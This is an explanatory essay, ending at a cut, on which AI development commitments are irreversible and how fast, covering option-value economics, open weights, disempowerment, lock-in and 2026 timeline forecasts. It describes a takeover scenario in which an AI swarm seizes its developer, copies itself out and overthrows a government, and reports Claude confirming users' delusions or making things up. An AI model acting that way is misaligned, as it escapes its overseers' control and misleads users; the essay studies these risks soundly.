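# Which commitments in AI development are irreversible, and on what timescales

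## What makes a commitment irreversible

An irreversible commitment is a step that people cannot undo, or that is so expensive or slow to undo that they are unlikely to try. Many steps in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) might qualify. Companies publish models that anyone can copy, pay for enormous data centres, and sell systems that schools and offices come to depend on. Governments regulate these activities or decline to. A company could reverse some of these steps within an afternoon, but others would take years to undo, and a few may be permanent. These differences matter because the usual advice is to take irreversible steps more slowly, and that only helps someone who knows which steps are irreversible and how much time is left.

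In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) thinks irreversibility is closer to a continuum than a yes-or-no property, and that the useful question about most effects is what it would cost to reverse them. Foresters can replant a logged forest at a price, but nobody can bring back people killed by air pollution. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen 2013) distinguishes how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can replace what was lost. People tend to overlook the last of these. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its handbook on weighing environmental costs and benefits, gives the example of an old forest that farmers clear and someone later regrows. The new forest may look just like the old one but have a different ecology.

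How irreversible a commitment is depends mostly on its window, its reversal time and its lasting loss. The *window* is the time left before a choice is no longer available. A couple who might want another child have a window, and it closes whether or not they have decided. *Reversal time* is how long it would take to undo a commitment after deciding to. A marriage has a reversal time of months where courts grant divorces quickly, and of years where the law requires a long separation first. Sunstein observes that if divorce were hard, people would sensibly do far more to keep their freedom before marrying. *Lasting loss* is what stays lost even after people have undone the commitment. A family whose house burns down can rebuild it in a year or two but will never get back the letters that were in the attic.

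A step can score very differently on these measures. Pulling a wisdom tooth is permanent but does the patient almost no harm. Sunstein uses this example to show that irreversibility alone is no reason for special caution; the change must also be for the worse and big enough to matter.

### Weights, open models and the frontier

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *model weights*. Developers set these numbers by training, which means running the model on huge quantities of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, described the weights in a 2024 report as encoding what a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run the model can use it. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used in training. According to *International AI Safety Report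 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, adding training compute still produces more capable models. The *frontier* means the most capable models in existence at a given time, so an unchanged model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter.

Users reach a *closed model* only through its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, without access to the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model can change it, limit it or switch it off for as long as the company keeps its copies of the weights to itself. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rescind access, the NTIA points out, because even if a hosting site deletes the file, people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI once released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system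 that no single party controls. Releasing a model's weights therefore becomes irreversible at roughly the moment of the first downloads.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is an early economic analysis of irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher criticized studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain outcomes as certain. In their main case, as Sunstein retells it, planners must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much either is worth. Arrow and Fisher argued that planners should not simply choose the option with the larger average benefit, because they can log a preserved forest later, when they know more, but cannot undo the logging. Planners should therefore mark down the expected benefits of an irreversible decision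 "to reflect the loss of options it entails".

In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. This is because only the reversible course leaves room to use information that arrives later.

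An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose that going ahead with a technology now earns 10 in the first year. Next year everyone learns whether the technology is good or harmful. There is an 80% chance that it is good, which is worth 30, and a 20% chance that it is harmful, which costs 100. Never going ahead is worth zero. The other plans come out as follows:

- Go ahead now, with no way back: 10 + (0.8 × 30) − (0.2 × 100) = 10 + 24 − 20 = 14.
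- Wait a year, and proceed only on good news: 0.8 × 30 = 24.
- Go ahead now, with the ability to undo it for 5 on bad news: 10 + 24 − (0.2 × 5) = 10 + 24 − 1 = 33.

If going ahead is final, waiting is better by 10, even though going ahead looks like a decent bet by itself. If people can undo it for 5, going ahead is better by 9. The odds, the gains and the possible harm are the same in both cases, so the best choice changes only because of reversibility.

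Waiting is better because it gives up the first year's 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) calls that 20 a quasi-option tax, meaning the expected loss in cases where decision-makers would reverse the decision if they could. A planner who had to pay this tax to go ahead would choose correctly even without considering future information.

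Irreversibility comes in degrees. In this example, the cost of undoing could rise from 5 to 50 before waiting became as good as going ahead, so a step that costs 40 to reverse is reversible enough for this decision. Slow reversal can do the same damage as expensive reversal. Suppose undoing still costs only 5, but takes so long that half of the harm happens first and is permanent. Bad news then costs 55, going ahead is worth 10 + 24 − 11 = 23, and waiting is again slightly better.

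*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists have two exact versions of it, which give different numbers for the same case, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out how they differ. *Quasi-option value* is the version that goes back to Arrow, Fisher and Henry. It takes the waiting as given and measures what the news adds:

$$\text{quasi-option value} = V^l(0) - V^p(0) = 24 - 4 = 20$$

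Here 0 means holding back in the first year. $V^l$ is the value to someone who expects to learn, and $V^p$ is the value to someone who can postpone but expects to learn nothing. The second person would go ahead next year based on the averages alone and get 24 − 20 = 4.

The other version, *real option value*, comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment. It compares the best plan when waiting is possible with the best plan when the choice is now or never:

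$$\text{real option value} = \max\{V^l(1), V^l(0)\} - \max\{V^n(1), V^n(0)\} = 24 - 14 = 10$$

The 1 stands for going ahead at once, and $V^n$ is the value when there will be no second chance.

The claim that waiting has option value may be true without settling whether to wait, because it may refer to quasi-option value. A positive real option value means that waiting is the better plan, but a positive quasi-option value does not. If the first year's earnings were 25 instead of 10, the quasi-option value would still be 20, but going ahead at once would be worth 29 against 24 for waiting, so the real option value would be zero.

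It is much less clear how large these values are outside invented examples. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. There are few other estimates.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Arguments from irreversibility are easy to make and to abuse, partly because every act is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction. In Sunstein's example, a man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is lost for good. So a project's opponents can truthfully call it irreversible, and its supporters can truthfully say the same of the delay. *The concepts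 of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews how environmental researchers use the word and finds that it often expresses a judgement as well as a description.

MichaelA (2023), in the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, proposes a better test: how much of a step's effect would remain if people came to regret it and acted on that regret? Some effects fade once nobody sustains them. If a campaign that pushes an issue up politicians' agendas turns out to have been a mistake, other business usually crowds the issue out again. MichaelA expects that, in most cases, this natural fading will reduce an effect more than active attempts to reverse it.

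Even with this test, some decisions involve serious losses either way. Money spent on equipment to cut greenhouse gas emissions can't be recovered, but without the cuts, more gases stay in the air for centuries. Sunstein concludes that the harm from emissions is the larger loss and justifies the spending. He has to compare the two losses to reach that conclusion, because both are irreversible. Some critics of AI regulation similarly argue that restrictions are hard to lift once they are in place.

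The example above puts the harm at 100, on the same scale as the earnings. Sunstein thinks that for some losses this misdescribes what people care about. Someone who mourns the extinction of the tiger is not describing a large negative sum, and the same presumably applies even more strongly to the extinction of humanity. Sunstein does not think that what is lost in such cases has infinite value, or that calling it unique tells anyone what to do. But anyone who uses an option-value calculation for these losses has to choose a number for them, and that choice is contestable.

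The second trouble is that waiting has value only if people will learn something in the meantime and the choice will still be there afterwards. Without the news in the example, waiting is worth 4 and going ahead is worth 14. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that if decision-makers cannot find out that a decision was wrong, the prospect of learning should not affect it. Even if the news will come, the opportunity might disappear during the year, perhaps because a competitor takes it. Once the chance of that passes about 42%, going ahead now is again the better bet, even counting the harm.

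Both conditions are in doubt for AI. The NTIA warned that evidence of the risks of publishing a model's weights might appear only after release, in which case people would learn less from keeping the model closed for a year than the example assumes. Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

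With AI, unlike with the redwoods, "wait" can mean holding back either the technology or its regulation until people know more. Which kind of waiting the theory supports depends on which step is harder to undo, how fast the evidence comes in, and which choice will still be open when it does. Economists' formal models of AI timing depend on much the same quantities.

### The candidates

People who study AI policy have proposed quite different things as the irreversible part, and they disagree about which should govern the timing of precaution. The main candidates are:

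- human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control over AI
- the release of model weights and the spread of the know-how behind them
- investment in chips and data centres
- reliance on AI by people and organisations
- the AI industry's political power
- the choice of one technical path over others
- restriction itself, including bans, rules and pauses

One view is that extinction or permanent loss of control should set the timing, because people could still change course after any of the other steps. A second is that the smaller commitments come first and matter more than they seem to, because together they can leave no one able to refuse the largest step by the time it has to be decided. A third is that restriction and delay are also hard to undo, and that people who propose them should explain how long they would take to reverse and what would be permanently lost, just as people who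 propose going ahead should.

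## The view that permanent loss of human control matters most

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. Humanity can repair a thinning ozone layer or learn to live with it, so that danger counts as endurable. Death, a life sentence or permanent severe brain damage is terminal for the person it happens to. An existential risk is a terminal danger to everyone. *Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as anything that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth early, or to destroy its potential for a good future permanently and drastically. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss as a kind of lock-in that leaves only bad futures open. Those futures might be a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed for good, or a dystopia that nobody can escape.

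If humans permanently lost control of AI systems, anyone left alive would lack the power to regain it, and people would lose almost everything they might otherwise have gone on to do. Some people therefore want this danger to set the timetable for precautions. A government that approves too many data centres can spend ten years undoing the mistake, but a society that has lost control of its AI systems can't undo that loss and can no longer correct its other mistakes. On this view, the first priority is to protect the ability to change course, and other commitments matter mainly insofar as they threaten it.

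The arithmetic behind the view is short. Let $b$ be the benefits that people give up if they delay a powerful technology by a year, $\Delta p$ the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe, and $V$ the value of the whole future if no catastrophe happens. Delay is worthwhile when

$$\Delta p \times V > b$$

If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, it is worthwhile whenever the future is worth more than 100 years of the forgone benefits. If it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, the future has to be worth more than 1,000 years of them. Someone who expects humanity to last a long time will usually accept that trade, even though $b$ includes the lives that faster medical progress might have saved, a loss Bostrom has stressed. The size of the risk reduction, $\Delta p$, is more doubtful. A pause barely lowers the risk if nobody learns how to build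 safer systems during it, and may raise the risk if it lets a more careless developer catch up.

### What counts as permanent

"Permanent" is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes an open question about whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. A population living under a tyranny might have a one-in-a-million chance of overthrowing it. Its potential is intact because a good future is still possible, but it has lost almost all of its expected value, which weights each future by its probability. Under a strict reading of the lost-potential definition, nothing irreversible has happened to these people, which seems wrong.

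*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a more practical test. Humanity is permanently disempowered when it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of regaining it, even if people are still alive and well off. Because the means must be realistic, a one-in-a-million chance of a successful revolt would not count.

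Handing work to AI doesn't meet this test by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki list three conditions that would keep the arrangement recoverable: people still have effective rights to decide, they have something to replace the AI with, and their institutions can revise the arrangement. A city council that lets an AI system run its budget meets all three conditions if it can dismiss the system and still employs people who know how to draw up a budget. Ten years later it may no longer meet them, even if it hasn't voted on anything since, because those employees have retired.

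Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more evidence before anyone predicts extinction. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Predicting extinction convincingly therefore requires explaining why intervention, survival and recovery would each fail. Disempowerment doesn't require such a disaster, so it is easier to argue for, and most recent literature on slow routes is about it.

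### The sudden route

Paul Christiano, who heads the research group Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described the sudden route in a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). It begins when AI systems become good enough to do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Within perhaps a year this could produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano thinks developers would probably lose control of their systems along the way. In the rest of the scenario, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's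 infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government.

Christiano describes the risk of an AI takeover within a year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and considerably higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

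Part of the argument is that people couldn't simply stop halfway, because if a company slowed down for safety reasons, a rival state could steal its models or methods and continue. Christiano told Patel that intruders with very little skill had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks proper security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. In his more worrying forecast, the window is about that long, so he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix security first. He admits that few others share this view.

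The 10% is one well-informed person's judgement, and it combines guesses about how soon superintelligence arrives, whether it escapes control, and whether people could still defeat it. The argument also depends on how fast AI improves, because people would have far more time to notice trouble and fix their security over ten years than over one.

### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without anyone seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without people, which limits how badly people can be treated. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than the deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because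 nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Firms make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complicated work around them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. A firm that insists on human judgement would then lose business to one that doesn't, and money would stop flowing mainly to workers. Some of the change would come early, because students who expect software to take over translation have less reason to spend years learning it. The software would then face fewer human competitors.

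On this view, people could lose control of the economy in a milder or a worse way. In the milder case, they stay rich through shares or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces, even while growth figures look excellent. In the worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

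States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think that need helps explain the spread of public schooling and the vote, and they point to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would be in a similar position. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might never refuse, and good enough surveillance could stop the crowd from gathering.

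The argument about culture is the most speculative. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community, which limits how destructive beliefs can become. AI systems that write and recommend much of what people read could sustain a harmful idea without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a minor example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in other companies' models.

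Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to correct each other moves the problem somewhere else. If wages collapse, for example, voters can make the government tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, whereas the state used to depend on their taxes, so it would have economic leverage over the people who are supposed to keep it honest. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content can also decide what they read. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

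Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story ends in catastrophe because it assumes people stay passive. Every feedback loop in it makes things worse, and none involves people becoming alarmed and organising. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank run, in which depositors who believe their bank will fail can bring it down even if its finances are sound. What people expect from AI should likewise change events, perhaps before the technology does. Jedlička therefore predicts protest movements, counter-movements and possibly serious social conflict, with countries adopting AI at different speeds and some trends reversing.

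This is a good objection to treating the gradual route as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances, but they show how each check could weaken, not that all of them will. The objection is weaker against the claim that the loss of control would be permanent. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and generals need soldiers, so opposition has to come while people are still needed. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but no particular reason to expect it in time. Conflict could also hasten permanent disempowerment, for example if a government used AI to put down a mass protest movement.

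### Why a bad order could last

Cruel regimes of the past still needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that these regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. The claim that an AI-run order could be permanent therefore needs an explanation of why it would be different. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the fullest one in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They went through the usual reasons that regimes end and asked which would still apply in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

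One reason is that values drift. A constitution's text may survive for centuries while each generation of judges reads it differently. But an AI system's goals are part of a digital file, which its owners can copy exactly, store in many places and check for errors. If people disagreed about what the founders wanted, the regime could run an early copy of the system and ask it.

Regimes also depend on enforcers, who sometimes defect. If the police, the army and the civil service consisted of AI systems that reliably shared the regime's aims, no disaffected officers could join a coup. Succession also threatens regimes, because dictators die and their heirs want different things or fight each other. Software doesn't age, and its owners can move it to new machines when the old ones wear out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built this way could very probably keep pursuing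 its original goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that no rival can overthrow the institution and that its AI systems hold the goals it intends. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee the second. The argument is therefore strongest for a lasting human dictatorship with obedient AI. AI systems that had escaped human control would have to guarantee their own successors' goals before their rule was equally stable. The same methods could lock in good values as well as bad ones, for example by preserving a decent constitution.

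Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history, identified lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and said it was backed by informal notes from Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but it is still an engineering argument about institutions that nobody has built. The case for early precaution doesn't depend on lock-in lasting trillions of years. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, an order that left people no realistic way out would count as permanent from the start. If it broke down after 300 years, the loss would be far smaller than the one Ord has in mind, and the $V$ in the calculation above would shrink with it, but nobody alive at the start would live to see the difference.

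### How long the window might be

If loss of control should set the timetable, the time left depends largely on how soon AI becomes capable enough to take control or make people unnecessary. Forecasts of that date moved a great deal during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier.

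Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They meant a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

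The group revised its forecast for several reasons, chiefly a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then re-estimated the date in several ways. Their own model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in AI developers' reports of how much the tools speed up their work gave mid-2028. They wrote the post quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and couldn't determine why their model had been wrong.

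Other people gave very different forecasts in the same month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the group's new estimates had moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his expectation of superintelligence by 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects things to take much longer.

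| Who | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
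| Ege Erdil | 10–20% chance of runaway progress in AI software within three years; full automation in 2040 as the median |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep improving AI research with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not that they can, and that progress would then speed up enormously. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't support much confidence in this and considers it too early to pause.

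METR's report influenced several of these forecasts, so they share some of their evidence, and the AI Futures Project's forecast could easily move back again. Still, even Erdil's lower odds leave a good deal of risk. If, for illustration, a third of the cases with runaway progress ended in loss of control, Erdil's 10–20% would imply a risk of about 3–7% within three years. Erdil might well put the fraction lower, since the two also disagree about how kindly such systems would treat people.

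The gradual route to loss of control has no comparable date. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, so slower progress, as Erdil forecasts, would give people more time without removing the risk. The process could already be under way while AI is still worse than the best human experts.

### Whether anyone would notice

Mowshowitz distinguishes the *point of no return*, after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out from there", from the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge, which may come much later. Mowshowitz also expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, with no single moment when somebody makes the fatal decision.

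People who wait for clearer evidence might learn of an invisible threshold for losing control only after they have crossed it. Those who worry about loss of control take this as a reason to act early. A sceptic can fairly answer that this reasoning would justify any restriction at any time, because no evidence could show that the restriction had come too soon.

The best answer is to track things that people can observe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of national income goes to AI rather than labour, what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular content people still create themselves. They admit that there is often no outside standard for how well a whole economy or culture serves people. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions are easier to check. A ministry could test whether its staff can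 run the benefits system for a week without AI, and the result would be useful even if the ministry did not know how close the point of no return was.

Researchers have begun to measure effects on individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal choices for them. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step.

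The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for some 40% of all use. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

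The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written, in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something rarely go back to the chatbot to say so. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers draw no conclusion about the cause, which could be a change in who was sending ratings. Users rated these cases more favorably than average, which fits the idea that people will often hand over control willingly.

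The study can't show whether any of this is permanent. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they don't know whether someone who let Claude run a courtship in December was still doing so in June. Some users who said they regretted a message had evidently begun to use their own judgement again. The study also measures individuals, whereas the gradual route involves institutions that stop needing people at all. Sharma and colleagues describe that as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment. To test for this, researchers would need to follow firms and government offices for years, recording which decisions they hand to AI and how often people manage to take one back.

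## The view that smaller commitments remove the choice first

People who agree that a permanent loss of control would be the worst outcome can still disagree about when precautions have to start. Long before such a loss, companies will have paid for data centres, offices will have rearranged their work around AI, and governments will have come to count on the tax income. People could undo any one of these steps. But those who favour early precautions worry that the steps together will make stopping so expensive that nobody does it, even when the danger is clear and stopping is still physically possible. They conclude that precautions have to start while people are still making the smaller commitments, which may be well before anyone can show that AI is dangerous.

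### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

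*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everybody knows about the pollution, but people have chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they can drive. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

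Forecasts can speed up entrenchment. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply, in which planners expect demand to grow and build power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. Companies that build data centres for expected demand could start the same circle.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that would be quick and cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. That means keeping several technologies going at once, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing options with a low "control cost", his term for what it costs to remedy a mistake. If nobody knows the control cost, people should choose the option with the lowest fixed costs, because they will lose less money if they abandon it. A hospital that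 followed this advice would rent its AI system by the month and keep enough nurses who could sort patients without it.

Collingridge admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy thinks this undermines his advice. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it, or how much flexibility was worth paying for. Croy would accept having some easily corrected options among those under development. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that his criteria, if taken seriously, could end the development of new technologies.

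Croy's objection is weaker for AI than for early cars, because researchers can already describe particular dangers and argue about their probability. But this answer implies that the dangers of AI are partly foreseeable, which makes the dilemma less severe.

### How the commitments add up

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will learn how dangerous advanced AI is mainly by using it, so the clearest evidence will come after wide adoption.
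2. Investment, adoption, political support and released models each make stopping more expensive or less effective.
3. These commitments feed one another, so the cost of stopping grows faster than the evidence of danger.
4. Governments stop a profitable technology only when the evidence of danger outweighs the cost of stopping.
5. So even when the evidence is strong, stopping will cost more than governments are willing to pay.
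6. Governments should therefore limit the smaller commitments while that is still cheap.

On this view, smaller commitments tend to reinforce one another. A company that borrows to build a data centre needs customers to repay the loan. Those customers reorganise their work around the product and lose the staff who knew how to manage without it. People whose jobs, savings or local taxes now depend on the product have a reason to vote and lobby against limits on it. If they win weaker limits, the next data centre becomes a safer investment.

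Released models can reduce what stopping would achieve. If people abroad can run copies of a model, a country that bans it bears all the burdens of the ban but gets only part of the safety benefit, so its voters have less reason to accept the ban.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect competition to push firms into relying on AI. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up, which the paper calls "self-reinforcing dependence". Firms first hand over emails and administrative tasks, then the running of departments and supply chains, and each decision is sensible because it saves time or money. The result is "irreversible entanglement", in which people have lost the skills to take over again and switching AI off would cut off their livelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of armed forces,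 since an army without AI would be outmatched.

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of these changes matters. Suppose stopping would cost 10 today, and today's evidence points to an expected harm of 5 from continuing. A government that compares the two won't stop. If the cost of stopping grows by 40% a year and the recognised harm by only 20%, stopping will never look worthwhile, however large the real danger. If the recognised harm grows by 60% a year instead, it overtakes the cost after a little over five years, when stopping costs about 57.

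Now suppose the government doesn't stop anything but limits growth in the cost of stopping to 20% a year, perhaps by making essential services keep staff who can work without AI. If the recognised harm still grows by 60% a year, it overtakes the cost in under two and a half years, and stopping then costs about 16. The view therefore supports limiting dependence more than it supports an immediate halt. The example leaves out what the limits themselves would cost.

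### Which steps are open to doubt

The first four premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. The least supported is the claim that the difficulty of stopping grows faster than the evidence of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues give no measurements of dependence and argue mostly by analogy. Testing the claim would require measuring both growth rates.

Evidence for controls may also build up faster as a technology spreads. The main reply to Collingridge, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well over the past few decades. Campaigners for controls often lose the first round or two, so rules lag behind the technology, but they catch up as the evidence grows. As more cars produce more smog, it becomes easier to show that the harm is serious, and as engineers improve the alternatives, it becomes easier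 to show that controls are affordable.

The article limits this optimism to damage that involves no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in the meantime. A city can clean its air twenty years late and still have clean air, but catching up twenty years late may be no use if a permanent loss of control is possible. So the case for timing precaution by the smaller commitments depends in large part on the possibility of a catastrophe, even though it doesn't use that catastrophe as the deadline.

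The article also explains that the risks of nuclear power and aviation, though both are complex and dangerous, are easier to control because a limited number of competent organisations run them and almost everyone agrees that they need strict rules. Training frontier models is similar in that few companies can afford it, but the article lists AI as a whole among "weakly defined" technologies, where a rule can easily cover the wrong things or become outdated after a small technical change.

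Reliance on AI may be reversible even if people could never switch it all off in a day, because they might be able to take it out of one service after another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. But countries rarely need to shut off a grid. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, replacing the stations over time while the grid kept running.

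Whether the losses from reversing a commitment are too great to accept also depends on what people expect to gain. In spring 2020, many governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, which few people would have believed possible a year earlier. But those governments could see the deaths and expected to reopen. They would have much less evidence to act on if an AI danger remained a forecast until very late. The argument does treat "hard to reverse" as "irreversible", which is justified only if the evidence stays weak while the losses from reversing grow.

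Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt is implausible, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They rely instead on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Entanglement would weaken that threat too. A state might disable a data centre that only trains models, but would hesitate if a country's hospitals also depended on it.

### Technologies that people withdrew late

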